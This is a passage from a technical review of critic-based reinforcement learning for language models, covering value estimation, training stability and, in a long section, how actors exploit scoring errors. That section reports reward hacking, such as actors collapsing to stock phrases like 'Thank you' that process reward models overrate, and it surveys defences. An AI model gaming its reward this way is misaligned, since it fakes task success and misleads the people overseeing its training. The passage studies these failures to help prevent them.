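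Li and colleagues tested whether flattening occurs outside language using FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent crosses a slippery grid without falling into holes. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and the true value of each square is known. As the grid grew, the critic's estimates became smoother and less accurate, so the problem is not unique to text. But the researchers kept the training settings fixed, so the critic had more squares to learn without a matching increase in training. This could explain the result without either proposed cause.

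### Training the critic at a few positions

Their remedy, SP³O, trains the critic at only three prefixes per answer, located 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through. Answers of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth at 95%. The critic still estimates a value at every token for the actor's update. Compared with PPO's critic, this one had a squared error 36%, 11% and 21% lower at the three main positions. The average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks were:

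| Actor | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 37.60 | 39.26 | 45.57 |
| 8 billion parameters | 48.50 | 47.91 | 50.51 |

Li and colleagues used λ = 1, so flat estimates did not bias PPO's average update. They point out, however, that the critic's errors still add noise to the gradient in any one batch. Less noise is therefore a plausible reason for the improvement, and the actor's updates did vary less with SP³O.

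In the ablations, which all used the smaller model, training at three to eight positions worked well, while 16 or 64 positions brought the results close to those of ordinary PPO. Three randomly placed positions scored only 36.59. If random positions are drawn uniformly from the answer, their loss equals the loss over all tokens on average, so the spread penalty is just as strong and the critic learns from fewer examples. The positions therefore need to be consistently far apart as well as few. Removing the fourth position, which mattered for long answers, lowered the score to 44.10 and raised the rate of repetitive text from 1.1% to 18.3%.

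Wang and colleagues instead changed the critic's output, so that it predicts how much each token changes the log-odds of success. The critic adds up these changes and converts the total into a probability, and it learns only from final outcomes. By Bayes' rule, each change is the logarithm of the ratio between the token's probability in texts that succeed and its probability in texts that fail. If the log-odds start at 0 and a sound first step is four times as likely in correct answers as in wrong ones, the step raises them to ln 4, which corresponds to a value of 0.8.

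With a fixed actor, 52.7% of changes were in the right direction with this method, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic trained with the same loss. When actor and critic trained together, the lead over PPO's critic was 4 to 7 percentage points for most of training. The actor's average mathematics score rose from 34.6 to 41.6 with four billion parameters and from 37.5 to 45.9 with eight billion. These gains are large for such a modest improvement in tracking, but part of them came from the new loss, since a standard critic trained with it also did better than PPO.

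Both remedies are hard to judge because the PPO baseline was much stronger in one study than in the other. The two studies used essentially the same seven mathematics benchmarks, and their eight-billion-parameter models had nearly equal scores before training, 23.1 and 23.6. After PPO training on different sets of problems, Wang and colleagues' model scored 37.5 and Li and colleagues' scored 48.5. This 11-point difference is larger than the gain from either remedy, and Li and colleagues' ordinary PPO model outscored the model that Wang and colleagues trained with an improved critic.

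## Keeping the actor and the critic stable together

The actor and the critic learn from each other. Every change in the actor makes the critic's estimates slightly out of date, and the actor learns from advantages computed from those estimates. An error in either model can therefore spread to the other and grow.

Suppose the critic has learned the exact values for the two-step problem: 0.5 at the start, 0.8 after a sound first step and 0.2 after a flawed one. The actor then quickly learns to check its work after a flawed step, and its success rate from there rises to 0.9. The flawed step now has a true advantage of +0.05 and the sound one −0.05. Until the critic catches up, training at λ = 0 still assigns −0.3 to the flawed step and +0.3 to the sound one. The actor therefore takes the flawed step less often, so the critic gets fewer examples to correct its estimate. At λ = 1, the outdated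 values would only add noise to the advantage estimates.

### Learning at two speeds

The classic way to keep training stable is to make the critic learn faster than the actor. Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, proved that this can work if the actor's step size, divided by the critic's, shrinks towards zero as training goes on. For example, if the actor's step size at update k is 1/k and the critic's is 1/k^0.6, the critic's steps are about 6 times as large after 100 updates and 40 times as large after 10,000. The critic can then settle before the actor changes much. Both step sizes must also shrink slowly enough that learning never stalls, but fast enough that the noise dies out.

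If the critic learns from complete outcomes, the gradient of the actor's objective is guaranteed to come arbitrarily close to zero repeatedly. If the critic bootstraps, the gradient is guaranteed to fall below any chosen threshold, provided λ is close enough to 1. A gradient near zero means small changes to the actor no longer help much, but the actor may still be far from the best policy.

The proof also requires the critic's estimate of Q to be a weighted sum of given features, which must be able to reproduce every component of the actor's gradient ∇log π. Such a critic doesn't need to learn Q exactly, because only the part of Q that these features can express affects the policy gradient. In the simplest version, the critic has one feature for each of the actor's parameters, so a language model's critic would need billions of features, while a value head typically uses a few thousand.

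*Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2022) reverses the usual speeds, so that the actor learns faster than the critic, and finds that training still converges with similar accuracy and computation. A fast critic approximates policy iteration, which evaluates a policy fully before improving it. A fast actor approximates value iteration, which improves the policy at every round of value estimates. In this theory, a clear difference in speed seems to matter more than which model is faster.

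### When a critic learns from its own estimates

A critic can become unstable even if the actor never changes. Suppose a critic with a single parameter w estimates the value of one prefix as w and the next as 2w. The text then ends with a reward of 0, so the correct value of w is 0. With bootstrapping, the target for the first prefix is 2w, so training on that prefix alone raises any positive w. This also raises the target, and w grows without limit.

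If the program trains on both prefixes equally often, w shrinks to 0, because the second prefix has a target of 0 and pulls w down four times as strongly as the first pushes it up. If the targets are observed outcomes, w shrinks no matter which prefixes the program trains on.

In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved that when a critic's estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features, bootstrapped training converges if states appear in training as often as the policy visits them, but can diverge if they appear with other frequencies.

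Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear critic that diverges even on correctly sampled data. The task has three states and no rewards, so every value is 0. As the critic's one parameter changes, its three estimates trace a spiral around the correct answer. Each bootstrapped target is closer to the center than the current estimates, but in a different direction. The point on the spiral nearest to that target is further out, so fitting the target moves the estimates away from 0. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called the example "somewhat contrived" and left open whether neural networks would diverge in this way. The problem disappears at λ = 1, because the critic then minimizes an ordinary squared error.

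Language model training breaks most of the assumptions behind these proofs. The critic is a deep network whose features change during training. The actor also keeps changing, which the analysis of bootstrapping does not cover. Many systems train on text from an older version of the actor. The actor's and critic's learning rates usually keep a fixed ratio. The critic's rate was 10 times the actor's in the main experiments of Qi and colleagues, and 2.5 times in the mathematics experiments of Wei and colleagues.

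Every answer ends, which helps keep training stable because the program can train the critic on observed outcomes instead of the critic's own estimates. This reduces the need for a slowly changing target critic like the one in Bahdanau and colleagues' translation system. The critic still has to learn from noisy data and keep up with the actor as it changes.

*T1* (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter agent to work in a computer terminal. It takes the same precaution as Schulman and colleagues, computing the actor's advantages with the critic's estimates from before the critic's update on the same batch. In a warm-up phase, it trains both the actor and the critic for one pass over a set of tasks, then keeps only the critic from that phase. This critic explained more of the variance in returns than one without a warm-up, although the two runs used different training tasks.

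### Stabilizing PPO one change at a time

Qi and colleagues call their recipe Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO). They developed it on the small set of solvable problems described earlier. They started from PPO with λ = 1 and usually kept each change when they made the next.

Under ordinary PPO, the training reward rose at first and then collapsed. PPO limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so a rare token's probability can rise by much less than a common one's. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.001 stops contributing once it reaches 0.0012, while one at 0.8 can rise to 0.96. Qi and colleagues switched to divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), which limits the change in the probability itself. With a limit of 0.1, the rare token could reach 0.101 and the common one 0.9.

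Training became stable even though the critic's training had not changed, which is good evidence that the actor's objective caused the collapse. The instability that returned at λ = 0.99 probably came from the critic's errors instead, so that setting became the stress test for the next changes.

The second change confined the critic's estimates to the range of possible rewards. A critic usually ends in a layer that can output any number z, and in this test it predicted values outside the range from 0 to 1. An estimate of 3 at one prefix would give the token before it a residual of at least +2 and the token after it one of at most −2, although no true advantage here can exceed 1 in size. Qi and colleagues converted the output as follows:

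V̂ = R_min + (R_max − R_min) · (1/2 + arctan(z)/π)

For rewards between 0 and 1, z = 0 gives 0.5 and z = 10 gives about 0.97. The extreme estimates disappeared, and the training reward approached 1 even at λ = 0.99. The method requires a known range, which is easy to set when answers are graded as correct or incorrect, but harder when a reward model's scores are unlimited or the return includes a KL penalty.

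Next, they trained the critic on the final reward, as VC-PPO does, instead of on a bootstrapped target. The training reward and the 2025 AIME scores became steadier, and the actor learned faster.

The fourth change removed advantage normalization, a common step that subtracts the batch's average advantage from each advantage and divides the result by the standard deviation. As an actor masters its training problems, its advantages and updates should shrink, but normalization keeps the updates large. If the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.02, the program multiplies each advantage by 50 instead of 2, which amplifies a lot of error. Without normalization, the actor reached about the same training reward but lost less of its score on the AIME problems, which it had not trained on.

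Qi and colleagues also object that subtracting the average can turn a small positive advantage negative. This argument is weaker, because subtracting the same number from every advantage works like a baseline and largely cancels out over many samples. Raw advantages may also shrink the last updates less than expected, which limits the argument about fading updates. Wei and colleagues, who kept normalization in their own PPO runs, point out that popular optimizers such as AdamW make the size of updates largely independent of the gradient's size.

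Larger experiments tested the bound and the raw advantages against a strong critic-based recipe. That recipe already used DPPO, outcome targets and length-adapted λ. On about 40,300 mathematics problems, BPCO earned more reward and its critic explained more of the variance in outcomes. In an ablation where the critic also saw the reference answer, removing the bound slowed training and lowered the AIME score, while restoring normalization had only a modest effect. The bound therefore seems more important than the raw advantages.

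The difference was also large for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters that uses only some of them for each token. Its AIME score stopped improving after the first 100 steps with the older recipe, but reached a much higher level with BPCO.

BPCO did better than a version of GRPO in two of three mathematics comparisons and about as well in the third. On open-ended prompts, where another language model graded the answers against a list of criteria, BPCO learned faster but GRPO eventually caught up. Both methods used the same number of answers per update, but the comparison left out the critic's extra computation and memory.

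### Answers that reach the length limit

When models reason at length, some answers reach the length limit before they are finished, a problem that the small test did not isolate. Their low rewards may be a poor measure of the quality of the reasoning, so developers often leave these answers out of training. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) shows that leaving them out of the critic's training can change what the actor learns to do.

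Suppose the actor chooses equally often between two methods. The short one always finishes and gets a reward of 0.5. The long one finishes one time in ten, with a reward of 0.9 when it finishes and 0 when it is cut off, so its expected reward is 0.09. If the actor and critic both train only on finished answers, the critic learns a value of about 0.54. Each short answer then has an advantage of −0.04 and each finished long answer +0.36, so the actor shifts towards the method that usually fails.

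A critic that also trains on cut-off answers learns a value of about 0.30. The advantages become +0.20 for short answers and +0.60 for finished long ones. Finished short answers outnumber finished long ones ten to one, so the actor shifts towards the short method.

The critic's estimate matters here even at λ = 1, because filtering breaks the rule that makes a baseline harmless. The gradients of log π average to zero over everything the actor might write, but not over finished answers alone. For a baseline b, the average update is

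E[R ∇log π(y | x) | finished] − b ∇log P(finished)

so a higher baseline pushes the actor away from finishing. If b is the average reward of finished answers, this expression is exactly the gradient of that average. The actor then maximizes its reward among finished answers and has no direct incentive to finish.

Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of removing cut-off answers from training, using a nine-billion-parameter model, 200 programming problems and a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they removed these answers from both the actor's and the critic's training, the reward for finished answers rose, but nearly every answer was eventually cut off. When they removed none, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Removing them only from the actor's training gave the highest overall reward, although that reward still dropped sharply near step 160.

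Even this version leaves some bias, because the actor never trains directly on cut-off answers. The bias shrinks to zero as these answers become rare.

### Prompts with noisy returns

Zhou and colleagues trace much of the remaining instability to differences between prompts. Some prompts lead to similar rewards every time, while others lead to widely varying ones. For a critic whose last layer has inputs h(s), the average squared size of that layer's gradient is

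‖h(s)‖² · [(V̂(s) − V(s))² + Var(R | s)]

The first term in the brackets is the critic's error, which training can reduce. The second is the noise in the return, which remains even if the critic is exact. Suppose the critic is exact for two prompts with equally large inputs, whose returns have standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.03. The noisier prompt still produces squared gradients 100 times as large.

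The difference can be especially large when rewards measure degrees of success. In one kind of programming task, some programs can barely be sped up, while others can be made more than a hundred times faster. Zhou and colleagues measured the critic's gradients for 512 answers at each of three stages of training. Prompts with noisier returns tended to produce larger gradients, and this pattern grew stronger later in training, as the formula predicts for a critic that is becoming more accurate.

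One remedy divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its returns. A lower limit on the standard deviation keeps prompts with nearly identical returns from receiving enormous weights. Because the divisor is positive, the division changes how strongly a prompt affects each update but not the best estimate for that prompt. But measuring the standard deviation took 16 or 32 answers per prompt, so this version of PPO loses one of the critic's main advantages over GRPO, the ability to learn from a single answer.

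They also split each batch into four parts for the critic's updates. Training programs usually cap the size of the gradient, so one extreme answer can shrink the contribution of every other answer in the same update. Splitting the batch limits this effect to a quarter of the answers, but smaller parts average out less noise. Without the new weights, performance dropped and then recovered when the critic used the whole batch at once, but it collapsed permanently with four parts. Both settings were stable with the weights.

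EasyPPO combines the actor-only filter, the weights and the smaller parts. The best validation scores were:

| Method | Programming | AIME 2024 | Questions with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO with the actor-only filter | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| PPO with a critic that predicts a distribution of returns | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
| VAPO | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

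Each score comes from the best point in a single run, so the 1.46-point lead on AIME could be chance. The difference in stability is larger, since every other method collapsed on at least one task and EasyPPO collapsed on none. On the programming task, Zhou and colleagues ran EasyPPO and the filter-only version three times each, and two of the filter-only runs collapsed while none of the EasyPPO runs did. This also suggests that EasyPPO is more stable, but if two of the six runs were going to collapse regardless of method, there would be a one in five chance that both were filter-only runs.

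PPO and EasyPPO both used λ = 1. With the same filter, changing only the critic's training made the actor's training more stable, so noise in the critic can seriously destabilize the actor even without bootstrapping.

### Training on answers from an older actor

Instability can also come from outdated training data. In asynchronous training, the actor updates as answers arrive instead of waiting for the slowest one. This saves time when an agent's attempts differ greatly in length, but one long attempt may contain tokens from several versions of the actor. GRPO adds further delay because it can't use any answer until the whole group is complete.

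*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAO, a method that uses one answer per prompt and trains on it as soon as it is ready. SAO relies on a critic because it has no group of answers to average. It also ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since the actor wrote it. In the mathematics experiments, it kept only tokens whose current probability was between 0.7 and 6 times the original. PPO's clip is less strict. For example, if a token's probability has halved and its advantage is positive, PPO still uses the token, while SAO ignores it.

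The experiments with Qwen3-30B-A3B help separate this problem from errors in the critic. Ordinary GRPO has no critic, yet it collapsed after about 160 steps. Adding SAO's limit made it stable, which suggests that outdated data caused the collapse. VAPO, which has a critic but lacked the limit, collapsed after about 90 steps. Hou and colleagues attribute that collapse to outdated data too. The GRPO result makes this plausible, but VAPO's critic may have contributed.

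With the limit in place, they made four changes to the critic. First, they updated it twice for each actor update, a practical version of learning at two speeds. After about 400 steps, this critic explained clearly more of the variance in returns than one updated only once per actor update.

The second is to freeze the critic's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. The critic's gradients were much larger than the actor's, and most of the excess came from these layers. Hou and colleagues suspect that pretraining already taught these layers to find the relevant tokens. Freezing the layers made the gradients smaller and smoother.

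The third change concerns text that the actor did not write, such as the output of a program it has run. SAO leaves these tokens out of the GAE sum and connects the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next:

δ = r + γV̂(first token of the next action) − V̂(last token of this action)

If the estimate is 0.5 when the actor finishes a command and 0.9 when it begins to respond to the output, the last token of the command has a residual of +0.4. The estimate of 0.9 depends on what the output contained, although Hou and colleagues describe this calculation as filtering out the randomness of the tool's output. A clearer benefit is that long outputs no longer weaken the link between a command and later results. At λ = 0.999, each 2,000 tokens of output would otherwise reduce the weight of everything after them to about 14%.

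Finally, they pretrained the critic on much more data and describe its poor initial estimates as a major bottleneck. The published ablations do not vary the amount of pretraining, but they cover several other parts of the method:

| Training method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| SAO with one critic update per actor update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| SAO with all critic layers trained | 90.6 | 74.5 |
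| SAO with only the limit on outdated tokens | 94.2 | 71.5 |
| GRPO with the same limit | 93.5 | 70.8 |
| VAPO without the limit | 91.3 | 69.0 |
| Average of recent rewards instead of a critic | 79.8 | 55.3 |

The full method scored highest on both tests, but it is uncertain how much each part contributed. Unfreezing the attention layers lowered the score by 6.7 points on AIME and by almost nothing on BeyondAIME, a harder set of problems, while the second critic update had a larger effect on BeyondAIME. On AIME, SAO with all critic layers trained also scored lower than the version with only the limit. Extra updates may be harmful unless the attention layers are frozen, or the differences may partly be noise.

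In another comparison, after 400 steps, separate advantages for each token led to scores of 89.8 on AIME and 66.8 on BeyondAIME, while giving every token in a turn the same advantage led to at most 87.3 and 62.8. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, SAO solved 29.8% of the problems, compared with 27.0% for GRPO with the limit and 23.0% for the original model.

In the last row of the table, the baseline was the average of the eight most recent rewards for each prompt. Such an average must also stay current as the actor changes. In a simulated writing task, Hou and colleagues changed the rewarded style twice during training. SAO recovered faster after each change than a method that used the average of the last 128 rewards, which still included rewards for the old style.

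In *SPO++*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to improve such averages without adding a critic. They store a success rate for each prompt and reduce the weight of older results by 12.5% with each new version of the actor, so a result loses about half its weight after five versions.

They also found a problem with advantage normalization. Suppose a 100-token answer has an advantage of +1 and a 300-token answer has −1. The average is 0 over answers but −0.5 over tokens, and the actor's loss averages over tokens. Normalizing over tokens instead of answers raised a measure of early learning by an average of 10.7 percentage points across three pairs of short runs with a small model. This shows that normalization can cause trouble even without a critic. It doesn't contradict the advice of Qi and colleagues to drop normalization, because both versions normalized the advantages.

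The Chinese developer Z.ai used SAO to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. It had trained its earlier models with GRPO. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the developers switched to PPO with a critic because GLM-5.2's tasks ran so long that they split each attempt into pieces, which were hard to average across a group. That would be a reason to use a critic even if its estimates were no more accurate than a group average. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then applied the recipe to a larger and more varied set of tasks for its next model, and SiliconANGLE lists SAO as part of that model's training software.

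## When the actor exploits errors in the critic

An actor exploits a scoring model when it finds text that the model overrates and learns to write more of it. This raises the score without improving the text, and researchers call it reward hacking.

The actor can exploit errors that follow a pattern it can repeat. Suppose a critic overrates every step that begins with "Clearly". This error has the same sign each time, so its effects add up, and the actor can trigger it by writing one word. If the critic instead overrates some steps by 0.1 and underrates others by 0.1, with no pattern the actor could repeat, the errors cancel over many texts. They add noise to training but don't push it in any direction.

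However, the actor gains little from exploiting some systematic errors. One example is the value flattening that Li and colleagues found, in which the critic's estimates barely change, so it gives little credit to any step. Flattening does harm indirectly, because the critic is also slow to lower an estimate that was too high.

### The argument that critics resist hacking

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that value models resist reward hacking, whereas process reward models are highly susceptible to it. Their own critic reasons in writing before it gives an estimate, but the argument would apply to any critic:

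1. Training uses the critic's estimate only as a baseline, which it subtracts from the outcome.
2. A baseline that doesn't depend on the chosen token leaves the average gradient unchanged.
3. The average update therefore still follows the gradient of the expected reward, and text that the critic overrates earns nothing extra.
4. The critic also keeps learning from the current actor's results, so its errors don't stay in place long enough to exploit.

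This argument is sound at λ = 1, but it concerns the average update, not the path that training takes. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to choose among three options with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They compared two baselines with equal variance, one 0.5 below the minimum-variance baseline and one 0.5 above it. Some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline settled on the second-best option, while all 15 with the higher one found the best. A low baseline makes most results look better than expected, so the policy commits to whatever it happened to try.

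They used natural policy gradient, a variant that makes very large updates after rare choices. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) studies the same variant and finds that a value baseline helps mainly by making updates less aggressive, not by reducing their variance. A pessimistic critic might therefore make a language model settle too early, but this would not draw the model towards text the critic overrates.

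The argument also assumes that the actor trains on all of its answers. Zhou and colleagues found that leaving out cut-off answers was harmful in programming, and the same harm appeared in mathematics.

### One flawed step under different uses of the critic

With bootstrapping, the critic is no longer only a baseline. In the two-step problem, suppose the critic correctly values the start at 0.5 and sound steps at 0.8, but values a flawed step at 0.9 instead of 0.2 when the actor writes it confidently. The estimate stays at 0.9 for k tokens, until the mistake becomes obvious, and then drops to the correct value.

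GAE credits the flawed step with the full rise of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, but it multiplies the later drop of 0.7 by λᵏ. All other residuals average to zero, so the step's average advantage is

0.4 − 0.7λᵏ

At λ = 1 this is −0.3, the true advantage. At λ = 0.95 it turns positive once k reaches 11, and training then reinforces the actor's flawed steps on average. Sound steps still receive +0.3 and compete with flawed steps for probability, so a flawed step becomes more common only when its advantage exceeds 0.3. That requires a delay of 38 tokens, or a sentence or two.

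| λ | Delay at which the flawed step's advantage turns positive | Delay at which the flawed step becomes more common |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 11 tokens | 38 tokens |
| 0.99 | 56 tokens | 194 tokens |
| 0.998 | 280 tokens | 972 tokens |
| 1 | Never | Never |

VAPO's length rule sets λ to 0.998 for a 10,000-token answer. At that setting, the critic would have to miss the mistake for about a tenth of the answer.

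How long the exploitation lasts depends on what the critic learns from. If it trains on outcomes, its estimate for the flawed step falls from 0.9, because four in five of these answers fail. When the delay is long, the flawed step stops becoming more likely once its estimate drops below 0.8, which would take two updates if each removed a tenth of the error. If the critic instead trains on a bootstrapped target with λ = 0.95 and the delay is 100 tokens, the target right after the flawed step is still 0.896. The correction spreads back from the end of the delay over many updates, and the actor keeps learning the flaw in the meantime.

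*Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) provides some practical evidence against trusting such estimates. When a system crash or similar failure cut off an agent's attempt, counting the missing reward as zero led to faster learning and a higher final success rate than filling in the critic's estimate. This suggests that the critic was inaccurate, but not that the agent had learned to exploit it, since the agent did not cause the crashes. An actor can, however, cause a cut-off by running to the length limit. If the training program fills in the critic's estimate there, the actor could receive a high value for a promising answer that it never finishes, even at λ = 1.

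Adding the critic's estimates to the reward removes the protection. Suppose each token earns a bonus equal to the current estimate. Over a delay of k tokens, the total reward averages 0.9k + 0.2 after the flawed step and 0.8k + 0.8 after the sound step, so the flawed step is ahead from the seventh token. Neither setting λ = 1 nor using a larger sample helps, because the flawed step really does have the higher return.

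### An exact critic with a faulty reward

The protection that Shan and colleagues argue for also preserves any faults in the reward the program supplies. If a reward model replaces the answer key and gives 0.9 to wrong answers that follow a confident flawed step, the exact value after that step is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92, which is higher than the 0.8 after a sound step. Training then favors the flawed step at every λ, and retraining the critic doesn't help because 0.92 is the correct value under this reward model. A more accurate critic lets the actor learn the flaw from fewer samples.

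In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far an actor can exploit a reward model's errors. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO to train an actor on a proxy's scores.

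The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained actor and the original one. The score peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the peak came later and was higher. A larger actor reached its peak at almost the same distance as a smaller one.

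Random errors alone cannot produce such a fall. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the share of any gain in the proxy's score that is real is

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, half of the gain is real. Optimization selects for noise in a fixed scoring model, which reduces the real gain, but a higher proxy score would still mean a higher gold score on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to text that differs from the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary responses that longer is better and then keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

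*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods such as DPO, so training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more training data would help. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, their theory predicts a gain roughly proportional to

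√min(log M, K)

For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 57.1% for M itself. A formula with log M fit almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but both formulas imply that returns diminish quickly. If the gain were proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train an actor, so the law may not hold for PPO.

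### Gaming process rewards

Process rewards give an actor more to exploit, because it can collect them at every step. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute this exploitation to the usual practice of summing the rewards. Suppose two planning steps score +0.8 each and a wrong calculation scores −1.1. The sum is +0.5, so training reinforces the first planning step even though the solution is wrong. Stopping after the plan would earn +1.6, and in their experiments actors did learn to plan without solving anything.

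Their method, PURE, scores a solution by its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the lowest score as its return, and later steps get zero. In the example, all three steps get −1.1. To implement this, PURE multiplies each step's reward rᵢ by a weight and then adds up the results as usual:

weight of step i = exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

At their setting of T = 0.1, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest reward.

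They trained a process reward model on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train three actors on about 8,000 mathematics problems. With a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, adding up the rewards caused a collapse at step 25. By step 80 the average score was around 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. PURE's average scores on five benchmarks were:

| Actor | Before training | Process rewards only | Outcome rewards only | Process rewards, with answers checked for 10% of problems |
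|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

These scores come from the best saved version of each actor, so they don't show what happened later in training. Every actor trained on process rewards alone eventually hacked them, and the seven-billion-parameter mathematics model did so at step 270. That model scored 53.3 when some answers were also checked, but this score depends heavily on one benchmark. On the other four, the averages are 45.4 for process rewards, 45.3 for outcome rewards and 46.0 for the combination. The checks more clearly helped by keeping training stable for longer.

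Scoring a solution by its worst step stops an actor from making up for mistakes with extra steps, but it encourages the actor to leave steps out. Adding a step can never raise the minimum score, so the safest solution contains as little as possible. Some of Cheng and colleagues' actors ended up writing "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model gave such text high scores because it scored each step without information about whether a solution would follow.

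In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) saw the same failure with a different process reward model, again scoring each solution by its worst step. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter actor on AIME problems using only these scores as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1 and accuracy fell to zero. The actor answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

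Tiwari and colleagues' other process reward model estimates the chance of success at each step, much like a critic whose weights are fixed. They used its score for the final step as the reward, which rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 during training, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what the actor had learned, they had its solutions to new problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average reward on these problems rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, but rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so style accounted for 43% of the gain. This was a harsh test, because the actor was too weak to earn much reward by solving such hard problems.

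Scoring models that are equally accurate can differ in how well they resist exploitation by an actor. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) compares a process reward model trained on human labels with one trained on a language model's own judgments of the same solutions. They were about equally good at choosing the best of eight solutions, with average scores of 60.0 and 60.1. When each was used to train the seven-billion-parameter mathematics model in PURE's setup, the actor hacked the reward model trained on human labels in fewer than 50 steps but showed no sign of hacking the other by the end of training. With Qwen2.5-7B, however, actors hacked both. The paper does not fully explain the difference.

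### Defences

Retraining the critic on outcomes requires no extra data collection, because training already produces the outcomes. It corrects errors in the critic's values but can't correct the reward. Retraining a reward model requires new judgments of the actor's current text. PRIME gets these from an answer checker, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) credits PRIME's frequent updates with reducing reward hacking. For judgments that come from people, Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final gold score by βd log k. Each doubling of the number of rounds would then add the same amount. They derived this estimate from their formula and did not test it.

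Checking final answers addresses the reward itself, but checking only a few may not be enough. In experiments by Gadetsky and colleagues, the seven-billion-parameter mathematics model quickly learned to exploit the process reward model trained on human labels, even when they checked answers for 10% of problems. The checker can also be wrong. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards in a run with answer checks, the checker began to accept long, highly repetitive answers as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

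OPPO, the method of Li and colleagues that compares token probabilities with and without the correct answer, uses the check to set the sign of each token's advantage, which is positive throughout a correct answer and negative throughout a wrong one. The estimates therefore affect only how credit is divided within an answer. This would greatly limit the gain from a confident flawed step, since 80% of such steps would receive a negative weight. However, a sound step before a wrong answer also gets a negative weight, as it does in GRPO.

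Ensembles combine several scoring models, for example by taking the lowest of their scores. If three models give the flawed step 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, the ensemble correctly gives it 0.2, but it has the same fault as its members if all three have learned to reward confidence. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles and pessimistic scores reduced overoptimization. One of these studies found that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", in the words of its title.

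Penalties limit how far the actor can go to raise a faulty score. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, however, a KL penalty acted like stopping training early. The gold score at any given distance from the original actor was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that the result may depend on their settings. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) recommends a reward that levels off at high scores, where hacking is more likely. Very large rewards also make the critic's task harder. Levelling off reduces the incentive to push the score higher, but an overrated text still ranks above a better one.

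Audits can find faults that none of these methods remove, but only if they examine what the actor writes during training. Tiwari and colleagues' actor learned to exploit a process reward model's style preferences, although rephrasing had barely changed the scores of a larger version of that model before the actor was trained. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) therefore searches for changes that make a solution wrong but raise its score, and keeps a varied archive of the results. Such an archive proves that certain faults exist but can't rule out others.

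Human auditors face a similar limit. If 1% of an actor's texts exploit a fault, a random sample of 30 has a 26% chance of including one, and raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of about 300. Reading the highest-scoring texts first should find faults sooner, because training makes those texts more common. But people can also prefer responses that only appear to be what they want, and Gao and colleagues note that their experiments exclude this source of error.

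## Critics that reason or see the answer

A critic's task is hard even when no actor is exploiting its errors, because it usually has to judge an unfinished solution in a single pass through its network, without knowing the answer. Researchers have tried to make the task easier by letting the critic write out its reasoning before it gives an estimate, or by giving it information that the actor doesn't have.

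### Why one pass may not be enough

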